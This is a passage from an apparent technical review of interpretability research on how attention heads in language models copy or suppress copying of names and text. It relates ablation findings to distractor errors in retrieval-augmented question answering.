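Switching off 32 token heads also led models to paraphrase text they should have copied exactly. Llama-2-7B rearranged a literary sentence and changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", but kept the general meaning. Llama-3-8B rewrote a loop in a program as a shorter expression that did the same thing.

A further intervention showed that the copied meaning didn't depend on a particular language. The researchers took the output of concept heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted it into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7B then produced the Chinese word for "child".

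Copying by meaning makes pattern-matching copying harder to distinguish from semantic confusion. The paraphrase of Distractor A about Marlow's public reading rooms would give a token induction head little to match. If the model still answered "Tom Birch", this would count as semantic confusion under the paraphrase test, but a concept head might have copied the name from a sentence with a similar meaning. If the model selected that sentence because it represents the two libraries alike, the error would be both copying and semantic confusion.

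The paraphrase test therefore shows whether errors depend on exact wording, but not whether copying took place. The reverse test, which uses the sentence about Tom Birch's board game, can still distinguish copying by wording from copying by meaning.

Copying involves finding a source and carrying its content to the answer, and Feucht and colleagues have stronger evidence for the second part. In the translation lists, a model might find the next word by matching meanings or by keeping track of its position in the list. Either way, the results do not show that a concept head would pick a distractor over a gold passage, because the study did not test how a model chooses between two passages.

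### Late layers and the words around a name

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied name copying in prompts that ended in "Answer:". One prompt stated that Einstein is the speaker's friend and asked for the friend's name. The study used 100 names and five templates with Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. The model could still copy the name when "Answer:" did not appear earlier in the prompt, so copying does not require the end of the prompt to match earlier text exactly.

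To find out which layers did the copying, He and colleagues let the final position read the name only within a limited run of layers. Outside that run, they replaced the name with an unrelated token or blocked attention to it. The model never recovered the name with runs of 8 to 12 layers in its first half, but it did with runs in its second half. One important group of layers was around layer 20 and another was near the end. Blocking attention to the name in these groups also caused the most failures. This experiment used four of the templates and excluded examples in which an initial intervention had led to a wrong name or garbled output.

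The words around the name also mattered. He and colleagues stopped those words from attending to the name but let the final position attend to everything. Almost half the time, the model then gave another form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two templates it often gave a wrong name or no name. When asked which of "apple", "mouse", "Nobel" and "flute" was a person's name, it answered "Mouse". Restoring the surrounding words' attention in only two layers brought back much of the exact copying.

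The surrounding words seem to influence how later layers read the name. They generally didn't store the name themselves, since nearly all answers failed when the final position could attend to them but not to the name. This is one way a sentence's wording could affect copying even when the prompt ends in "Answer:", but He and colleagues didn't vary how well the sentence matched the question. Their prompts also named only one person, so the experiment can't show which of two people a model would choose.

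A search for the distractor's exact name can undercount wrong-entity answers, because the model may answer with another form of the name. If a distractor names George Orwell and the model answers "George", the search would miss the error.

### Heads that suppress copying

*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two heads in GPT-2 small that reduce copying by lowering the score of a token the model is about to repeat. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) identifies "memory heads", which promote an answer learned in training, and "in-context heads", which promote the answer given in the prompt. Ortu and colleagues later proposed that the heads favouring true answers work by suppressing false statements.

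Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether these heads suppress only falsehoods or copying in general. Their prompts began with the word "Redefine" and a false statement, for example that Australia's official language is Indonesian, then repeated the statement's opening words for the model to complete. They strengthened the heads by multiplying the attention paid to the stated answer, which increased the number of true answers. They then replaced the false statement with the true one. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should have made little difference, but the share of true answers fell below 90% for GPT-2 with attention multiplied by 5, and below 70% for both GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B with attention multiplied by 10.

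This favours general suppression, although multiplying attention by 10 is a large disturbance. Pythia's failures were mostly replies of "the" or "also", which could result from damage as well as from suppressed copying. General suppression would be of limited help in retrieval-augmented question answering, because the gold passage and the distractor both supply names to copy.

In the same study, Campregher and colleagues tested sentence pattern by writing the false statement and the unfinished sentence in three structures. One was plain, one began with "Consider" and the subject, and one began with "Many people know" and the subject. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 prompts for which the model, apparently GPT-2, gave the true answer with no head strengthened.

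| Unfinished sentence | False statement: plain | False statement: "Consider" | False statement: "Many people know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.1% | 21.9% | 19.3% |
| "Consider" | 6.0% | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| "Many people know" | 7.5% | 2.6% | 0.1% |

In every row, the model gave the fewest true answers when the two structures matched. Each row keeps the unfinished sentence and the false claim the same, so this is good evidence that a matching sentence structure makes the false answer more likely. But a different structure raised the share of true answers to at most 22%, so most failures did not depend on a full match. Even when the structures differed, the statements shared the subject and much of the other wording.

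This result has limited generality because the word "Redefine" encourages the model to accept the false statement, GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the counts don't separate copies of the false answer from other errors.

### Why switching off heads can mislead

Disabling an important head can have little effect, because other heads may do the same work. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much GPT-2 small benefits from seeing a random sequence a second time. Disabling the five heads identified as induction heads removed 60.8% of this benefit. Disabling a group of thirty that included them removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of the same size. Most of the additional heads had almost no effect when disabled alone.

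When a head is disabled, other heads can also take over its function. *Copy Suppression* found that disabling one of two suppressing heads often made the other suppress more. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests that a model can make up for the loss of some induction heads when a task depends on repeated meanings.

A large effect can also mislead. *HeadMem* compared its retrieval heads with random sets of 16 heads, but some of these sets contained a single head whose removal was especially harmful, which could have made a random set look as important as the retrieval heads. With that head left on, disabling each of the five random sets gave a score between 69.0 and 86.1 on a long-context test, while disabling the retrieval heads lowered the score to 54.4.

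Most of these experiments don't require the model to copy the right answer from a passage. In the experiments on capital cities, the models could recall it from training, so suppressing all copying could help them. A model that has to find "Anna Reyes" in the gold passage must copy her name. Switching off copying heads could therefore reduce answers of both "Tom Birch" and "Anna Reyes", so an experiment with retrieved passages would need to count both.
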